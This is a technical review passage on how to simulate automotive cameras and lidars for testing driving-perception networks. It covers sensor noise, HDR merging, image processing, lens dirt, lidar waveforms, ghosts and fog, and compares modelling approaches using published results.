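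Photons arrive at random moments. If a pixel collects $S$ electrons on average, the actual count varies from exposure to exposure with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{S}$, which engineers call shot noise. The circuit that measures the charge adds read noise, with a standard deviation $\sigma_r$ that does not depend on the light. Heat frees $D$ further electrons. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

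$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{S}{\sqrt{S + D + \sigma_r^2}}.$$

Yan and colleagues leave out $D$ because exposures in driving are so short.

Liu and colleagues estimate in *ISETHDR* that a pixel 1 to 3 micrometres wide collects only a few dozen photons in the dark parts of a night scene, even with a 16-millisecond exposure. If a dark pixel receives 30 photons and the sensor's quantum efficiency is 60%, the pixel holds 18 electrons. With a read noise of 3 electrons, its signal-to-noise ratio is $18/\sqrt{18+9} \approx 3.5$. A bright pixel that receives 15,000 photons holds 9,000 electrons, and its ratio is $9{,}000/\sqrt{9{,}000+9} \approx 95$. Read noise lowers the dark pixel's ratio from 4.2 to 3.5 but barely changes the bright pixel's.

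Noise can make it hard for a network to separate a pedestrian from the road in the dark. If the pedestrian gives 18 electrons per pixel and the road gives 24, the difference is 6 electrons, but the noise in that difference is about 7.7. In the bright part of the image, with 6,750 electrons against 9,000, the contrast is the same but the difference is 18 times the noise. Averaging over 100 pixels of pedestrian and 100 pixels of road reduces the noise tenfold, which is enough to make a nearby pedestrian clear even in the dark. A distant pedestrian, or a shoulder visible beside a van, may not cover 100 pixels.

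Film grain in a game engine is a visual effect with no count of photons behind it. Yan and Dansereau (2024), in *TaCOS*, found that Unreal Engine has no realistic noise model, so they added noise after rendering, with a variance of

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{G}{G_0}\,\sigma_p^2\,I + \frac{G^2}{G_0^2}\,\sigma_r^2.$$

Here $I$ is the pixel's brightness, $G$ is the camera's gain (how much it amplifies the signal), and $G_0$ is the gain at which they measured a real camera's shot noise $\sigma_p$ and read noise $\sigma_r$. They photographed a chart of grey bars, rebuilt it in the simulator, and found that noise rose with brightness in the same way in real and simulated pixels.

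They also compared three real cameras with simulated versions on matching image features between frames. The simulated cameras found more matches than the real ones, but the three ranked in the same order. A simulator can evidently be good enough to choose between cameras even if it overestimates their performance.

### Merging exposures

A pixel that holds 10,000 electrons and has a read noise of 3 electrons can record brightnesses that differ by a factor of about 3,300. In a night scene with headlamps, brightnesses can differ by a factor of 100,000. Automotive sensors cover this wider range by recording the scene at several sensitivities and merging the results.

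Liu and colleagues simulated a sensor of this kind in *ISETHDR*. Each pixel contains a large light detector and a small one that is 100 times less sensitive. The camera reads the large detector twice, with high and low gain, and the small detector once. To merge the three readings, the simulation divides each by its gain and sensitivity to put them on the same scale. It averages the two readings of the large detector where both are valid, uses only the low-gain reading where the high-gain one saturates, and uses the small detector where both saturate. In their simulated tunnel, the large detector captures the dark interior and the small one captures the bright exit. If the small detector can hold as many electrons as the large one, the dynamic range grows to about 330,000 to 1.

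Other cameras take several exposures in quick succession and merge them. A moving child appears in a slightly different place in each, so the merged image can show a double edge. The ISETHDR scenes contain no movement, so they can't reproduce this fault.

A game engine stores brightness as numbers with a very wide range and compresses them at the end, so the tunnel and its exit both come out clean without merging separate readings. The simulated image therefore lacks the double edges and sudden changes in noise that a real camera produces where it switches from one reading to another.

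### The image signal processor

The steps of an ISP vary between cameras, and manufacturers often keep them secret, but most ISPs perform the following.

- **Demosaicing** estimates the two missing colours at each pixel from its neighbours. It softens edges and can leave coloured fringes on thin objects such as railings.
- **Denoising** smooths out random variation and may remove faint detail with it.
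- **White balance** multiplies the colour channels so that grey objects look grey in any light. A simple method, known as grey-world, assumes that the average of the whole image is grey, so it multiplies red by the average of green divided by the average of red.
- **Tone mapping** compresses a wide range of brightness into the 256 levels of an ordinary 8-bit image.
- **Compression** discards detail that a person is unlikely to miss, so that the image takes up less space.

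Tone mapping can change how much the dark pedestrian stands out from the road. Suppose the camera maps 10,000 electrons to white. With even scaling, the pedestrian's 18 electrons would become level 0 of 255 and the road's 24 would become level 1. The tone curve of the common sRGB image format raises them to about 6 and 8, which doubles the difference but leaves it tiny. Another curve would give a different result.

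Game engines skip demosaicing because they already have all three colours at each pixel, and they use a tone curve, such as CARLA's film curve, that looks good on a screen. Jungerman and colleagues include basic versions of demosaicing, denoising, tone mapping and compression, but have not yet added automatic exposure or automatic white balance.

How much image processing matters to a network depends on the images it was trained on. Liu, Lian and colleagues (2019), in *Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection*, trained car detectors from scratch on simulated daytime images and tested each one on the kind of image it had learned from. A detector trained on unprocessed sensor data did about as well as one trained on processed images. Two very different tone curves also gave equal results, even though some of the images looked terrible to people.

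A car's perception software has usually learned from one real camera, so a simulator has to imitate that camera. *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark that recreates real traffic in simulation, reports that a detector scored lower on the benchmark's images than on the real nuScenes dataset. It attributes the drop mainly to the sensor data, including the type of image signal processor (ISP), the compression, the resolution and the frame rate. The comparison did not vary these factors one at a time, so their ranking is a judgement, but the explanation is plausible because similar drops appear between real datasets from cars with different cameras.

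### Water and dirt on the lens

Game engines usually simulate rain falling in front of a clean camera, but on a real car, drops also settle on the lens or windscreen. Each drop acts as a small lens that bends light from a wide part of the scene into a few distorted pixels. Hao, You and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From Synthetic Photorealistic Raindrop for Single Image Raindrop Removal*, calculate each drop's shape and the path of light through it. Their images, which include rainy drives, come with masks marking every affected pixel.

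Adding the damage to recorded images takes less computation. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) adds dirt, water blur, fog-like soiling and scratches. It places the dirt patches at random within a grid and makes them stronger where the image is bright, since dirt shows up most against a bright background.

Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, measured how simulated dirt on the cameras affects a 3D detector. They took the shapes of real dirt marks from another dataset and blurred the parts of each nuScenes image that those shapes covered. With cameras alone, the detector's mean average precision fell from 35.6% to 20.9%. With cameras and lidar together, it fell only from 68.5% to 65.7%.

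The detector had never trained on dirty images, so part of the loss comes from unfamiliarity, and training on such images could probably recover some of it. The method also treats every mark as a blur, although mud blocks light and water drops bend it. Still, a loss of two fifths in a camera-only system is too large to dismiss, and a simulator whose lens is always clean can't reproduce it. A closed-loop test would also need the drops to run, merge and disappear under the wipers as the car drives.

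### The Elmquist study: changing one component at a time

Modelling all these steps is a lot of work, and some may make no difference to a network. Elmquist, Serban and Negrut tested this in *Camera simulation for robot simulation* (2022) by changing one part of a virtual camera at a time.

In the main experiment, a one-sixth-scale vehicle drove around a course of red and green cones in an indoor laboratory. A simulator with real-time ray tracing reproduced the laboratory and modelled the vehicle's camera, a 2-megapixel USB device. The standard version had 20 lamps, reflections on the floor, an accurate lens model and four light samples per pixel. Some variants used a single lamp, removed the reflections, took one sample per pixel, simplified the lens model or replaced it with a pinhole. Others added noise or demosaicing, or changed the exposure or white balance.

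They compared real and simulated images by a detector's response instead of by pixels, using a method from their companion paper *A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation* (2022). The method scores each detected cone from 0 to 1 by how well the detector's box overlaps the true one, then compares the scores of real and simulated cones in similar surroundings. A difference of 0 means the detector performs equally well on both.

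For a detector trained on real images, the pinhole camera made the simulation much less realistic, probably because it changed the shape of the cones near the edges of the image. Most other changes had little effect. For detectors trained in simulation, white balance mattered most. The real camera had not balanced its colours properly, so the standard simulation copied its colour cast. Correcting the virtual camera's white balance made it less like the real camera, and the resulting detector did far worse on real images than on its own simulated images.

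Noise, demosaicing and the number of samples per pixel made little difference. The variants left a difference of 0.1 to 0.3, except for the white-balance variant and an image translation network that restyled the whole picture, which came closest to reality. Elmquist and colleagues considered a difference of that size too large to be confident in a detector trained in simulation. Since no single camera component closed the gap, much of it probably came from the virtual laboratory.

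A repeat of the test on street scenes used images from the game Grand Theft Auto V as the simulation and the Cityscapes dataset as reality. The task was semantic segmentation, which assigns a class such as road, car or person to every pixel. When the game images were used to test a network trained on Cityscapes, matching the colour balance brought them closer to reality, while adding noise and lens distortion moved them further away. When they were used for training instead, matching colour and brightness had the opposite effect, producing networks whose performance was less similar to reality.

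The lens result from the game images shows only that a network responds to distortion, because the added distortion came from the laboratory camera and not from the one used to record Cityscapes.

The finding on noise applies to fewer conditions. The real images in both experiments had noise below half of one 8-bit brightness level, because the cameras had already processed them and the researchers had reduced their size. Elmquist and colleagues then added noise of the same strength everywhere, with a standard deviation of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Noise can be stronger in night driving. If the camera raises its gain until 625 electrons produce white, the noise in the dark pixel with 18 electrons is about 0.03 after the sRGB curve and before any denoising, three times what they added. Their result is good evidence that noise hardly matters in well-lit scenes. They say that other tasks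 and algorithms may be sensitive to effects that made no difference here.

### Night, glare and high contrast

The best evidence on difficult lighting comes from physically based camera simulators, which track light in physical units from the scene to the sensor. The main examples are the ISET tools from Brian Wandell's group at Stanford University, which include a version for driving called ISETAuto. The software traces full spectra through each glass surface of a lens, converts the light into voltages and then digital values, and applies an ISP.

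In their 2019 experiments, Liu and colleagues simulated about 5,000 city scenes, each lit by a measured sky between 7 am and 7 pm. They recorded the distance at which a car detector's average precision fell to 0.5. In bright sun, the best of the three exposures tested (0.12 milliseconds) gave about 140 metres, and the other two gave 125 and 100 metres. In dim late-afternoon light, the best exposure (12 milliseconds) gave about 130 metres, while a wrong choice cut this to 35 metres or less. At 30 mph, a car covers the lost 95 metres in about seven seconds.

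In one scene, the camera made that mistake by itself. Its automatic exposure measured the light in the middle of the image, where a shiny white car stood, and set a short exposure. A red car in the shadow of a building came out dark and noisy, and the detector missed it. Merging three exposures made the red car detectable. Such scenes were too rare to affect the average score. A simulator that doesn't link exposure to noise would show the red car clearly.

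Yan and colleagues added noise and motion blur of varying strength to images from CARLA. They used two cameras with different pixel sizes, mounted in the same position, and reported scores as mean average precision.

| Simulated condition | Camera with 1.55-micrometre pixels | Camera with 3.75-micrometre pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Noise and blur as measured on a real camera | 0.318 | 0.289 |
| Noise × 10 | 0.263 | 0.286 |
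| Noise × 20 | 0.234 | 0.276 |
| Motion blur × 2 | 0.297 | 0.259 |
| Motion blur × 4 | 0.271 | 0.255 |

The camera with small pixels performs better at the measured noise level because it records more detail, but at ten times that noise the camera with large pixels does better. A developer who compared them in a noise-free simulator would choose the wrong one for driving in the dark. The noise multipliers are arbitrary, however, and a factor of 20 may exceed anything a car encounters on a real road.

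The night scenes in *ISETHDR* gave more mixed results. Liu and colleagues rendered 2,000 country roads four times each, lit separately by the sky, headlamps, streetlights and other lamps, so they could combine the images to simulate any time of day. Merging three readings per pixel left the average score for cars at 0.39 and raised the score for people only from 0.224 to 0.244. A sensor with some clear pixels raised the score for cars from 0.32 to 0.35. But in one scene, headlamps behind a motorcyclist saturated the area around the rider, who stayed visible only in the merged image. Liu and colleagues argue that an average can hide cases where a sensor design matters.

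These results are consistent with the Elmquist study, which tested an evenly lit laboratory and ordinary street images. For daytime tests with a typical camera, a developer should get the lens geometry and colour processing right before spending time on noise. For a test with a pedestrian near oncoming headlamps, exposure, noise and flare are also priorities.

The Stanford evidence is limited because it comes from comparing simulated images with other simulated images. The group has checked parts of the system against measurements, including its sensor model and lens calculations. It also photographed night traffic with a Google Pixel 4a phone at exposures from 5 to 40 milliseconds and simulated similar scenes with a model of the same phone. In both sets of images the flare spread over a similar area, and at the longest exposure it hid much of the cyclists in front of the headlamps. This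 similarity is encouraging, but it was judged by eye. Neither study ran a detector on matching real and simulated night images, which would show how much of the gap between simulated and real images the extra physics closes.

Speed also limits these simulators. Chen and colleagues report that ISET needs more than an hour to compute an image, far too long for a closed-loop test. Jungerman and colleagues reduce the computation by rendering each scene once, without noise or blur, and applying the camera model afterwards, so a developer can try another exposure time or sensor without rendering again. This works in open loop, where the camera follows a fixed path, but a closed-loop test still requires rendering every new position.

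## Simulating a lidar from laser pulse to point cloud

A lidar reports only a position and a strength for each point, but it derives those few numbers from a much richer signal, by steps that manufacturers rarely disclose. A developer simulating a lidar therefore has to model the physics of the laser pulse and also work out how the sensor processes the returning light.

### One pulse, out and back

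Suppose a lidar on a car's roof fires at a parked car 50 metres ahead. The laser emits a burst of infrared light that lasts a few nanoseconds. *Review of the Learning-based Camera and Lidar Simulation Methods for Autonomous Driving* (Haghighi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains that eye-safety rules limit the power of that burst and therefore the sensor's range. A beam that spreads by 3 milliradians (about a sixth of a degree) is 15 centimetres wide when it reaches the parked car. The paint scatters the light in many directions, and a tiny fraction returns to a detector beside the laser.

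The detector measures the incoming light over time. This record, the waveform, contains a steady background from sunlight, random noise and a peak for each surface that the beam hit. A chip in the sensor looks for peaks that rise above a detection threshold. If a peak arrives a time $t$ after the pulse left, the surface lies at the distance

$$d = \frac{ct}{2},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light and the division by two accounts for the trip there and back. A peak after 334 nanoseconds means 50 metres. A timing error of one nanosecond moves the point by 15 centimetres. The distance and the direction of the shot together give a point in 3D, and the height of the peak gives its strength.

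*LiDAR-in-the-loop Hyperparameter Optimization* (Goudreault, Scheuble and colleagues, 2023) models the typical steps inside the chip. The chip smooths the waveform with a copy of the emitted pulse to suppress noise, subtracts the background light, finds where the signal rises above a threshold and keeps the highest peak. These steps shrink the data about a thousandfold. Raising the threshold removes false points caused by noise, but also discards weak reflections from dark or distant objects.

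The lidar's settings can greatly change the result. Goudreault and colleagues searched automatically for better values of laser power, pulse length and threshold, which raised a 3D detector's mean average precision from 7.33% with an expert's settings to 46.86%. The low starting score suggests that the expert's settings suited the task badly, so a gain this large is probably not typical. But even with a perfect model of the street, a simulator with the wrong settings would produce the wrong point cloud.

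### How the signal weakens with distance

The lidar range equation gives the power $P_r$ that arrives at the detector. In the form used by Manivasagam, Bârsan and colleagues, in *Towards Zero Domain Gap*, it is

$$P_r = \frac{P_t\, D_r^2\,\eta_{\text{atm}}\,\eta_{\text{sys}}\,\sigma}{4\pi R^4\beta_t^2}.$$

Here $P_t$ is the power of the pulse, $D_r$ the diameter of the receiver's opening, $\beta_t$ the angle by which the beam spreads, and $R$ the distance to the target. The two $\eta$ terms are the fractions of light left after losses in the air and in the sensor. The cross-section $\sigma$ combines how much light the target intercepts with how strongly it reflects that light back towards the sensor.

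For a target smaller than the beam, $\sigma$ is constant and the received power falls as $1/R^4$. The outgoing pulse spreads over an area that grows as $R^2$, so the fraction that hits the target falls as $1/R^2$. The reflected light also spreads on the way back, so the fraction of it that reaches the receiver falls as $1/R^2$ too.

A surface that fills the beam catches the whole pulse at any distance, so only the spreading on the way back weakens the signal. For a matt surface with reflectivity $\rho$, tilted by an angle $\theta$ from facing the sensor, $\sigma$ equals $\pi\rho R^2\beta_t^2\cos\theta$. Putting this into the equation leaves

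$$P_r = \frac{P_t\, D_r^2\,\eta_{\text{atm}}\,\eta_{\text{sys}}\,\rho\cos\theta}{4R^2}.$$

A disc 10 centimetres across fills the 3-milliradian beam out to 33 metres. If its distance then doubles to 66 metres, its signal falls to a sixteenth, whereas the signal from a wall, which still fills the beam, falls only to a quarter. A road also fills the beam, but the beam meets it at a shallower angle as distance increases. Since $\cos\theta$ for the road is the lidar's height divided by $R$, the signal falls as $1/R^3$ and is 125 times weaker at 50 metres than at 10.

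Reflectivity also limits range. Haghighi and colleagues report that a typical automotive lidar detects a surface of 10% reflectivity at up to about 50 metres and one of 80% at 120 metres. Under the $1/R^2$ rule, eight times the reflectivity should give $\sqrt{8}$ times the range, or 141 metres, before any extra loss in the air. Sensors also vary a lot. One that NVIDIA tested still detected returns from most of its pulses off a panel of 5% reflectivity at 102 metres.

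### A beam across the edge of a car

The 15-centimetre beam will often land partly on the parked car and partly on something behind it. Suppose 60% of the light hits the car's rear corner, which reflects 20% of it, and the other 40% hits a wall 6 metres farther away, which reflects 50%. The two echoes arrive after 334 and 374 nanoseconds. Their relative strengths are

$$\frac{0.6\times0.2}{50^2} = 4.8\times10^{-5} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.4\times0.5}{56^2} = 6.4\times10^{-5}.$$

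The wall returns the stronger echo even though most of the light hit the car. A lidar that reports two returns per pulse gives a point on each surface, but one that reports only the strongest gives a point on the wall, so the car looks slightly narrower than it is.

Whether the sensor can separate two echoes depends on the length $W$ of the pulse. *End-to-End LiDAR optimization for 3D point cloud registration* (2026) gives the range resolution as $\Delta R = cW/2$, which is 1.5 metres for a 10-nanosecond pulse. The car and the wall are farther apart than that, but if a pedestrian stands 1 metre behind the car's corner, their echoes arrive less than 7 nanoseconds apart and overlap. The chip may find one broad peak and report a point in the empty space between the car and the pedestrian.

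### Dropped pulses and false points

Ray drop occurs when the returning light stays below the detection threshold. A distant black coat may reflect too little light. A car door hit at a shallow angle acts partly as a mirror and deflects the pulse away from the sensor, while a side window lets most of the light into the car. The missing points therefore cluster on particular objects and at particular angles.

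Glass and polished metal also create ghosts, which are points where no object exists. Suppose a pulse hits a shop window 10 metres away, bounces to a parked car 8 metres from the glass and returns by the same route. The sensor calculates the point's position as if the light had travelled in a straight line, so it records a point 18 metres away, inside the shop. A window reflects only about 8% of light that hits it head-on, and light on this path reflects off the window twice, which leaves about 0.6%. Ghosts of dark objects are therefore usually too weak to register, but number plates can produce strong ones.

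Ikeda, Hara and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ghost-FWL* that more sensitive sensors register more ghosts. They recorded raw waveforms in ten places with a lot of glass and labelled each peak as an object, glass, a ghost or noise. Using a network trained on these labels to remove ghosts cut ghost-induced false detections by a factor of 50. They collected real data because they thought simulating ghosts required too much computation and was physically inaccurate.

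Retroreflectors, such as traffic signs and number plates, cause a different set of errors because they return far more light than the detector can handle. Many newer lidars use single-photon detectors, which cannot register another photon for a short dead time after each detection. When Jungerman and colleagues pointed such a lidar at a stop sign, the dead time of about 11 nanoseconds biased the detector towards the earliest photons, making the sign appear nearer and dimmer than it was. The same dead time can hide a surface up to 1.65 metres behind a bright one if one beam hits both.

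Scheuble, Holzhüter and colleagues (2025), in *Lidar Waveforms are Worth 40x128x33 Words*, examined the full waveforms of a production lidar, the MicroVision MOVIA L. A traffic sign produced a peak about 0.8 metres in front of the expected position, then a second, lower peak. Some of the light reflected by the sign also bounced off the sensor's front cover, travelled to the sign and back again, and produced a false echo at twice the sign's distance.

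Bright light also scatters inside the sensor and reaches neighbouring pixels, so a sign can be surrounded by a halo of false points, an effect called blooming. Scheuble and colleagues model its strength as $Be^{-\alpha s}$, where $s$ is the distance from the edge of the sign. With their average $\alpha$ of 3 and $s$ in metres, the strength halves every 23 centimetres. *Ghosts in the Point Clouds* (2026) measured the spread directly by shining a light into a lidar from 49 directions and recording which other pixels responded.

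Pulses from another lidar can also enter the detector. If one arrives 100 nanoseconds after the sensor fires, it creates a phantom point 15 metres away. Two lidars are rarely synchronised, so these points scatter at random. Foreign pulses also leave recognisable traces in the waveform. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) uses these traces to recover the scene.

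### Fog, rain and snow

Fog weakens a lidar's signal on the way out and on the way back, for a combined factor of $e^{-2\alpha R}$, where $R$ is the distance to the object and $\alpha$ is the fog's extinction coefficient. As a rule of thumb, $\alpha$ is 3 divided by the visibility. With a visibility of 50 metres, an object 20 metres away returns 9% of its usual signal, and one 40 metres away returns less than 1%.

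The droplets also reflect light, most strongly close to the sensor, so the waveform begins with a broad hump that can be higher than the peak from a real object. A lidar that reports only its strongest returns may then report fog and discard the car. To measure how often this happens, *Fog-FWL* (Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues, 2026) recorded raw waveforms from a lidar facing cars parked 10 to 20 metres away, with fog released from a machine between them.

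| Share of the cars' signal that got through the fog | Beams with the object among the three strongest peaks |
|---|---|
| 70% or more | 87.1% |
| 40 to 70% | 65.8% |
| Below 40% | 34.9% |

In the densest fog, the object gave the strongest peak in only 11.6% of beams. The measurements used patches of artificial fog at short range, so results in natural fog may differ. Still, the measurements show that the sensor often receives the car's echo and then discards it.

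Scheuble and colleagues found the same in a fog chamber. With conventional peak-finding, the range at which the lidar recovered half of the weak targets fell from 43 metres in clear air to 29 metres in fog. A neural network that processed the full waveforms from the same sensor reached 65 metres in clear air and 57 metres in fog.

Raindrops and snowflakes are much larger than fog droplets and farther apart, so they tend to produce isolated false points instead of a hump. They also block part of the beam. *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds both effects to simulated clear-weather data by random sampling. It uses the rain rate, the distance and the spread of the beam to estimate how much light is lost, then removes points and inserts false ones accordingly. A learned model adjusts the strength of the remaining points.

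Rain makes the road reflect less of a lidar's light back to the sensor, and trucks on wet roads throw up spray that can look like a solid object. A simulator that only filters a dry scene's point cloud leaves out both effects.

### The scan

A spinning lidar turns a column of lasers around a vertical axis, usually ten times a second. The Velodyne HDL-64E has 64 lasers and returns about 110,000 points per turn. Manufacturers often aim more of the lasers near the horizon, where distant cars and pedestrians appear. Each unit differs slightly from its data sheet.

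Many simulators take only the number of lasers and the total field of view as input, and space the beams evenly. Sixty-four beams spread evenly over 27 degrees are 37 centimetres apart at 50 metres, so about three of them hit a child 1.2 metres tall. A real sensor with beams 0.2 degrees apart near the horizon would hit the same child with about seven. *Augmented LiDAR Simulator for Autonomous Driving* (2018) corrected this error by marking the real points from each laser and fitting a cone to them to find the laser's true angle.

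Each turn takes about 100 milliseconds, so a car at 30 metres per second (67 mph) moves 3 metres during one sweep. If the car fills 10 degrees of the circle, the beam crosses it in 2.8 milliseconds, during which it moves only about 8 centimetres, so its shape stays almost correct. Its position is less reliable, because a label that gives the car's position at the end of the sweep may be up to 3 metres away from the points.

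Distortion is greater for nearby vehicles. A car 4.5 metres long and 2 metres to the side spans about 97 degrees of the scan, so the beam takes 27 milliseconds to cross it. At 30 metres per second, the car moves 0.8 metres in that time.

The lidar's own movement distorts the whole scene. Software can correct this using the car's known motion, but the correction can leave other moving vehicles more distorted. If a car alongside drives at the same speed as the lidar, the raw points show its true shape because neither moves relative to the other. The correction straightens the walls and parked cars but makes the moving car appear 0.8 metres too long or too short. Fixing that error would require knowing the speed of every other vehicle.

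To reproduce all this, a simulator has to give each ray its own firing time and move the lidar and the traffic between rays. *LiDARsim* (Manivasagam, Wang and colleagues, 2020), a simulator built at Uber's self-driving unit and the University of Toronto, updates the traffic 360 times per sweep, so a car at 30 metres per second moves in steps of 8 millimetres. A simulator that freezes the world during the sweep produces neither distortion.

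Recordings can pose the opposite problem, because many already contain the correction. To train a generator of lidar data, *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025) had to undo it by estimating when the sensor had recorded each point.

### Lidars without a spinning head

Solid-state lidars either steer their light without a spinning assembly or light up a whole area at once. The MOVIA L fires many pulses for each pixel, and its single-photon detectors add up the photons that arrive in each short time interval, or bin. The resulting histogram serves as the waveform.

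A simulator of this design has to model how the counts saturate. If a pixel has $N$ detectors and $\lambda$ photons arrive in one bin on average, the probability that a given detector registers anything is

$$a = 1 - e^{-\lambda/N}.$$

With nine detectors, one photon gives an average count of 0.95, 30 photons give 8.7 and 300 give 9, so the sensor can hardly distinguish a bright surface from one ten times brighter.

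The scan pattern also changes the errors. The solid-state lidar in *Ghosts in the Point Clouds* lights six rows at a time, so glare from a retroreflector appears in a horizontal band instead of a round halo. A simulator that adds a round halo to every lidar would put this lidar's false points in the wrong places.

Flash lidars light the whole field of view at once, which avoids sweep distortion. However, their pixels differ in noise, and light or current can leak between them. *Simulation-Driven Approach for Occlusion-Based Non-Line-Of-Sight Detection Using a Low-Cost Flash LiDAR* (2026), which studies detecting objects around corners, measured each pixel's noise with the lidar's emitter covered and added the resulting noise map to the simulated data. Networks trained without the map failed on real data. Maps with the right overall amount of noise but in the wrong pixels also worked poorly,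 so a single average noise figure from a data sheet would not have been enough.

Frequency-modulated lidars emit a continuous beam whose frequency rises and falls, and compare the returning light with the outgoing light. The difference in frequency gives both the distance to a surface and the speed at which it approaches or recedes. At a wavelength of 1,550 nanometres, an approach speed of 30 metres per second shifts the frequency by $2v/\lambda$, about 39 megahertz. *AevaScenes* (2026), a dataset recorded with six such sensors on each car, reports no blooming on retroreflectors and no interference from other lidars. A simulator of these lidars can omit those two effects but needs the velocity of every surface, including turning wheels and a pedestrian's swinging legs.

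### Four ways to model a lidar

The models in common use differ mainly in how much of the pulse they represent.

| Model | What it reproduces | What it needs to know about the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| One ray per pulse, first hit returned | Distances and shapes; approximate strength if the materials are known | Angle and firing time of each beam |
| Several rays per beam | Also multiple echoes at edges | Also the width and profile of the beam, and which returns the sensor reports |
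| Full waveform | Also noise, merged echoes, saturation and fog | Also the pulse shape, the detector's behaviour, the threshold and the peak-finding steps |
| Physics with a learned correction | Whatever regular differences the training recordings contain | Many recordings from the same kind of sensor, matched to simulated sweeps |

**One ray per pulse** is the simplest approach, and CARLA uses it. A formula determines the strength of each return and whether the ray is dropped. *Augmented LiDAR Simulator for Autonomous Driving* multiplies the pulse's energy by factors for the material, the angle and the air, and reports a point only if the result exceeds a threshold. Its formula leaves out the $1/R^2$ loss, which is by far the largest effect of distance in clear weather.

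A simulated lidar can also scan the wrong shapes. Manivasagam, Wang and colleagues found that CARLA's lidar hit simplified collision shapes instead of the detailed vehicle models. A detector trained on CARLA data scored an average precision of 11.5% on difficult vehicles in real KITTI recordings, and 42.2% when the training data came from rays that hit the detailed models.

Game engines can also compute the strength of a return from the material and the angle at which the pulse hits it. Jansen, Huebel and Steckel (2022) did this on a graphics processor in *Physical LiDAR Simulation in Real-Time Engine*. They found the result accurate when compared with a real lidar, but heavily dependent on infrared measurements of the materials.

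When a ray hits a surface in NVIDIA's simulator DRIVE Sim, the simulator sends out new rays for the reflected and transmitted light, so it can produce ghosts and returns from behind glass. NVIDIA compared a simulated lidar with a real one on flat panels of known reflectivity at distances from 7.5 to 102 metres. For the panel with 5% reflectivity at 22.5 metres, the real lidar returned 92% of the expected points and the simulated one 99%. At 102 metres the figures were 93% and 95%, but the real lidar's percentage varied two and a half times as much between sweeps as the simulated one's.

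Return strength was harder to check. Two real experiments with 5% reflectivity panels at similar distances gave average strengths that differed by a factor of two. The simulation came within 7% of one of them, but this is weak evidence of accuracy when the measurements disagree so much. NVIDIA attributed some of the differences to the lidar's internal calibration, which it did not fully know. A flat panel on an empty test track is also much easier to simulate than a curved, shiny car.

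Casting **several rays per beam** lets a simulator reproduce a pulse that hits both the car's edge and the wall behind it. The simulator fires, say, nine rays within the width of the beam, weights each by the beam's intensity at that point and groups the hits by distance. If six land on the car and three on the wall, the pulse has two echoes. HELIOS++, a land-surveying simulator described in *Mind the Domain Gap* (2025), samples the beam this way to build waveforms.

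The beam's profile is rarely public, but a laboratory can measure it. In *Physically-Based Simulation of Automotive LiDAR*, Dudzik, Roschani and colleagues (2025) measured it in steps of 0.01 degrees for two commercial sensors, the Valeo Scala 2 and the Blickfeld Cube 1. Their model also includes blooming and sunlight. It leaves out ghosts because it follows light over only one bounce, and it does not run in real time.

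**Full-waveform simulation** computes how much light returns at each moment, then simulates the sensor's chip. Goudreault and colleagues built such a simulator on CARLA. It takes distances and materials from CARLA, combines neighbouring rays into one waveform, adds random photon noise and runs the peak-finding steps. CARLA has no infrared lighting, so the simulator estimates sunlight from the red channel of a camera image.

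Scheuble and colleagues added retroreflectors and fog to this simulator and checked it against waveforms from the MOVIA L. They then left out one part of the model at a time. The errors below are typical differences per time bin between the simulated and measured waveforms.

| Scene | Full model | With one part changed or left out |
|---|---|---|
| Matt panels in clear air | 0.768 | 0.987 with a generic pulse shape |
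| Matt panels in fog, 80 metres visibility | 1.843 | 3.084 without the reflection from nearby fog; 3.370 without any fog model |
| Traffic signs | 1.165 | 4.025 without the second peak; 1.230 without the echo at twice the distance |

The second peak from traffic signs was by far the most important part, and it depends on the detector's dead time, which data sheets may not list. The fog result is less convincing because the model's fog settings came from the same waveforms it had to match.

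The simulator in *Fog-FWL* models drifting plumes instead of uniform fog and follows light that scatters several times between droplets. Its 12,000 frames should let researchers train a network on simulated fog and test it on real fog, but no results of this kind have appeared yet.

The larger obstacle is the firmware. Goudreault and colleagues call commercial lidars "IP-protected black boxes". Researchers with access to waveforms have usually had help from a manufacturer or built their own sensor. Even the MOVIA L could output its waveforms only through a debugging interface, at one frame every two seconds instead of 15 a second, which was too slow to record moving traffic. Scheuble and colleagues used a conventional procedure for the peak-finding steps because the real one was secret.

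Other developers can adjust the unknown settings until the simulated points match real ones. This can work for ordinary scenes, but several combinations of power and threshold may fit those scenes equally well and still give different results for a dark coat in fog. Reconstructing waveforms from recorded points, as the jamming study does with public datasets, has a similar limit because the points don't include echoes that the threshold removed.

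**Physics with a learned correction** avoids the firmware problem by imitating the firmware's results. *LiDARsim*, the classic example, built virtual streets and vehicles from recorded lidar data, placed each vehicle where it had stood in a real sweep and cast one ray per pulse. The real sweeps contained about 10% fewer points than the simulated ones. A neural network then learned to predict the probability that the real sensor would register a return for each pulse. Its inputs included the distance, the angle, the return strength recorded earlier for that surface and which laser fired. The simulator removes points at random according to these probabilities.

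To measure the benefit, Manivasagam, Wang and colleagues trained vehicle detectors on 100,000 sweeps of each kind and tested them on real ones.

| Training data | Average precision on real sweeps |
|---|---|
| Simulated, no points removed | 69.2% |
| Simulated, a random 10% removed | 69.4% |
| Simulated, points removed by the network | 71.6% |
| Simulated, exactly the points missing in reality removed | 72.3% |
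| Real | 75.2% |

Removing points at random barely helped, which counts against CARLA's default of discarding 45% of points that way. The learned network achieved most of the possible gain. But even with perfect ray drop, the detector scored 2.9 points lower than one trained on real data, so other differences, such as errors in the reconstructed shapes, must also have mattered.

*LiDARsim* could only remove points, so it could not add a ghost point or a second echo, and it left return strength for later work. *Learning to Simulate Realistic LiDARs* (2022) predicts return strength and ray drop from camera images, so the streets don't have to be reconstructed first. A network can learn from camera images that number plates give strong returns and windows often return nothing, but not how a black coat reflects infrared.

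Newer work gives the network more physical information. The 2026 simulator for rain and snow provides the angle of each surface and an infrared reflectance from NASA's ECOSTRESS library of measured materials. The simulator chooses the material from the object's label, but the label "vehicle" doesn't distinguish black paint from white.

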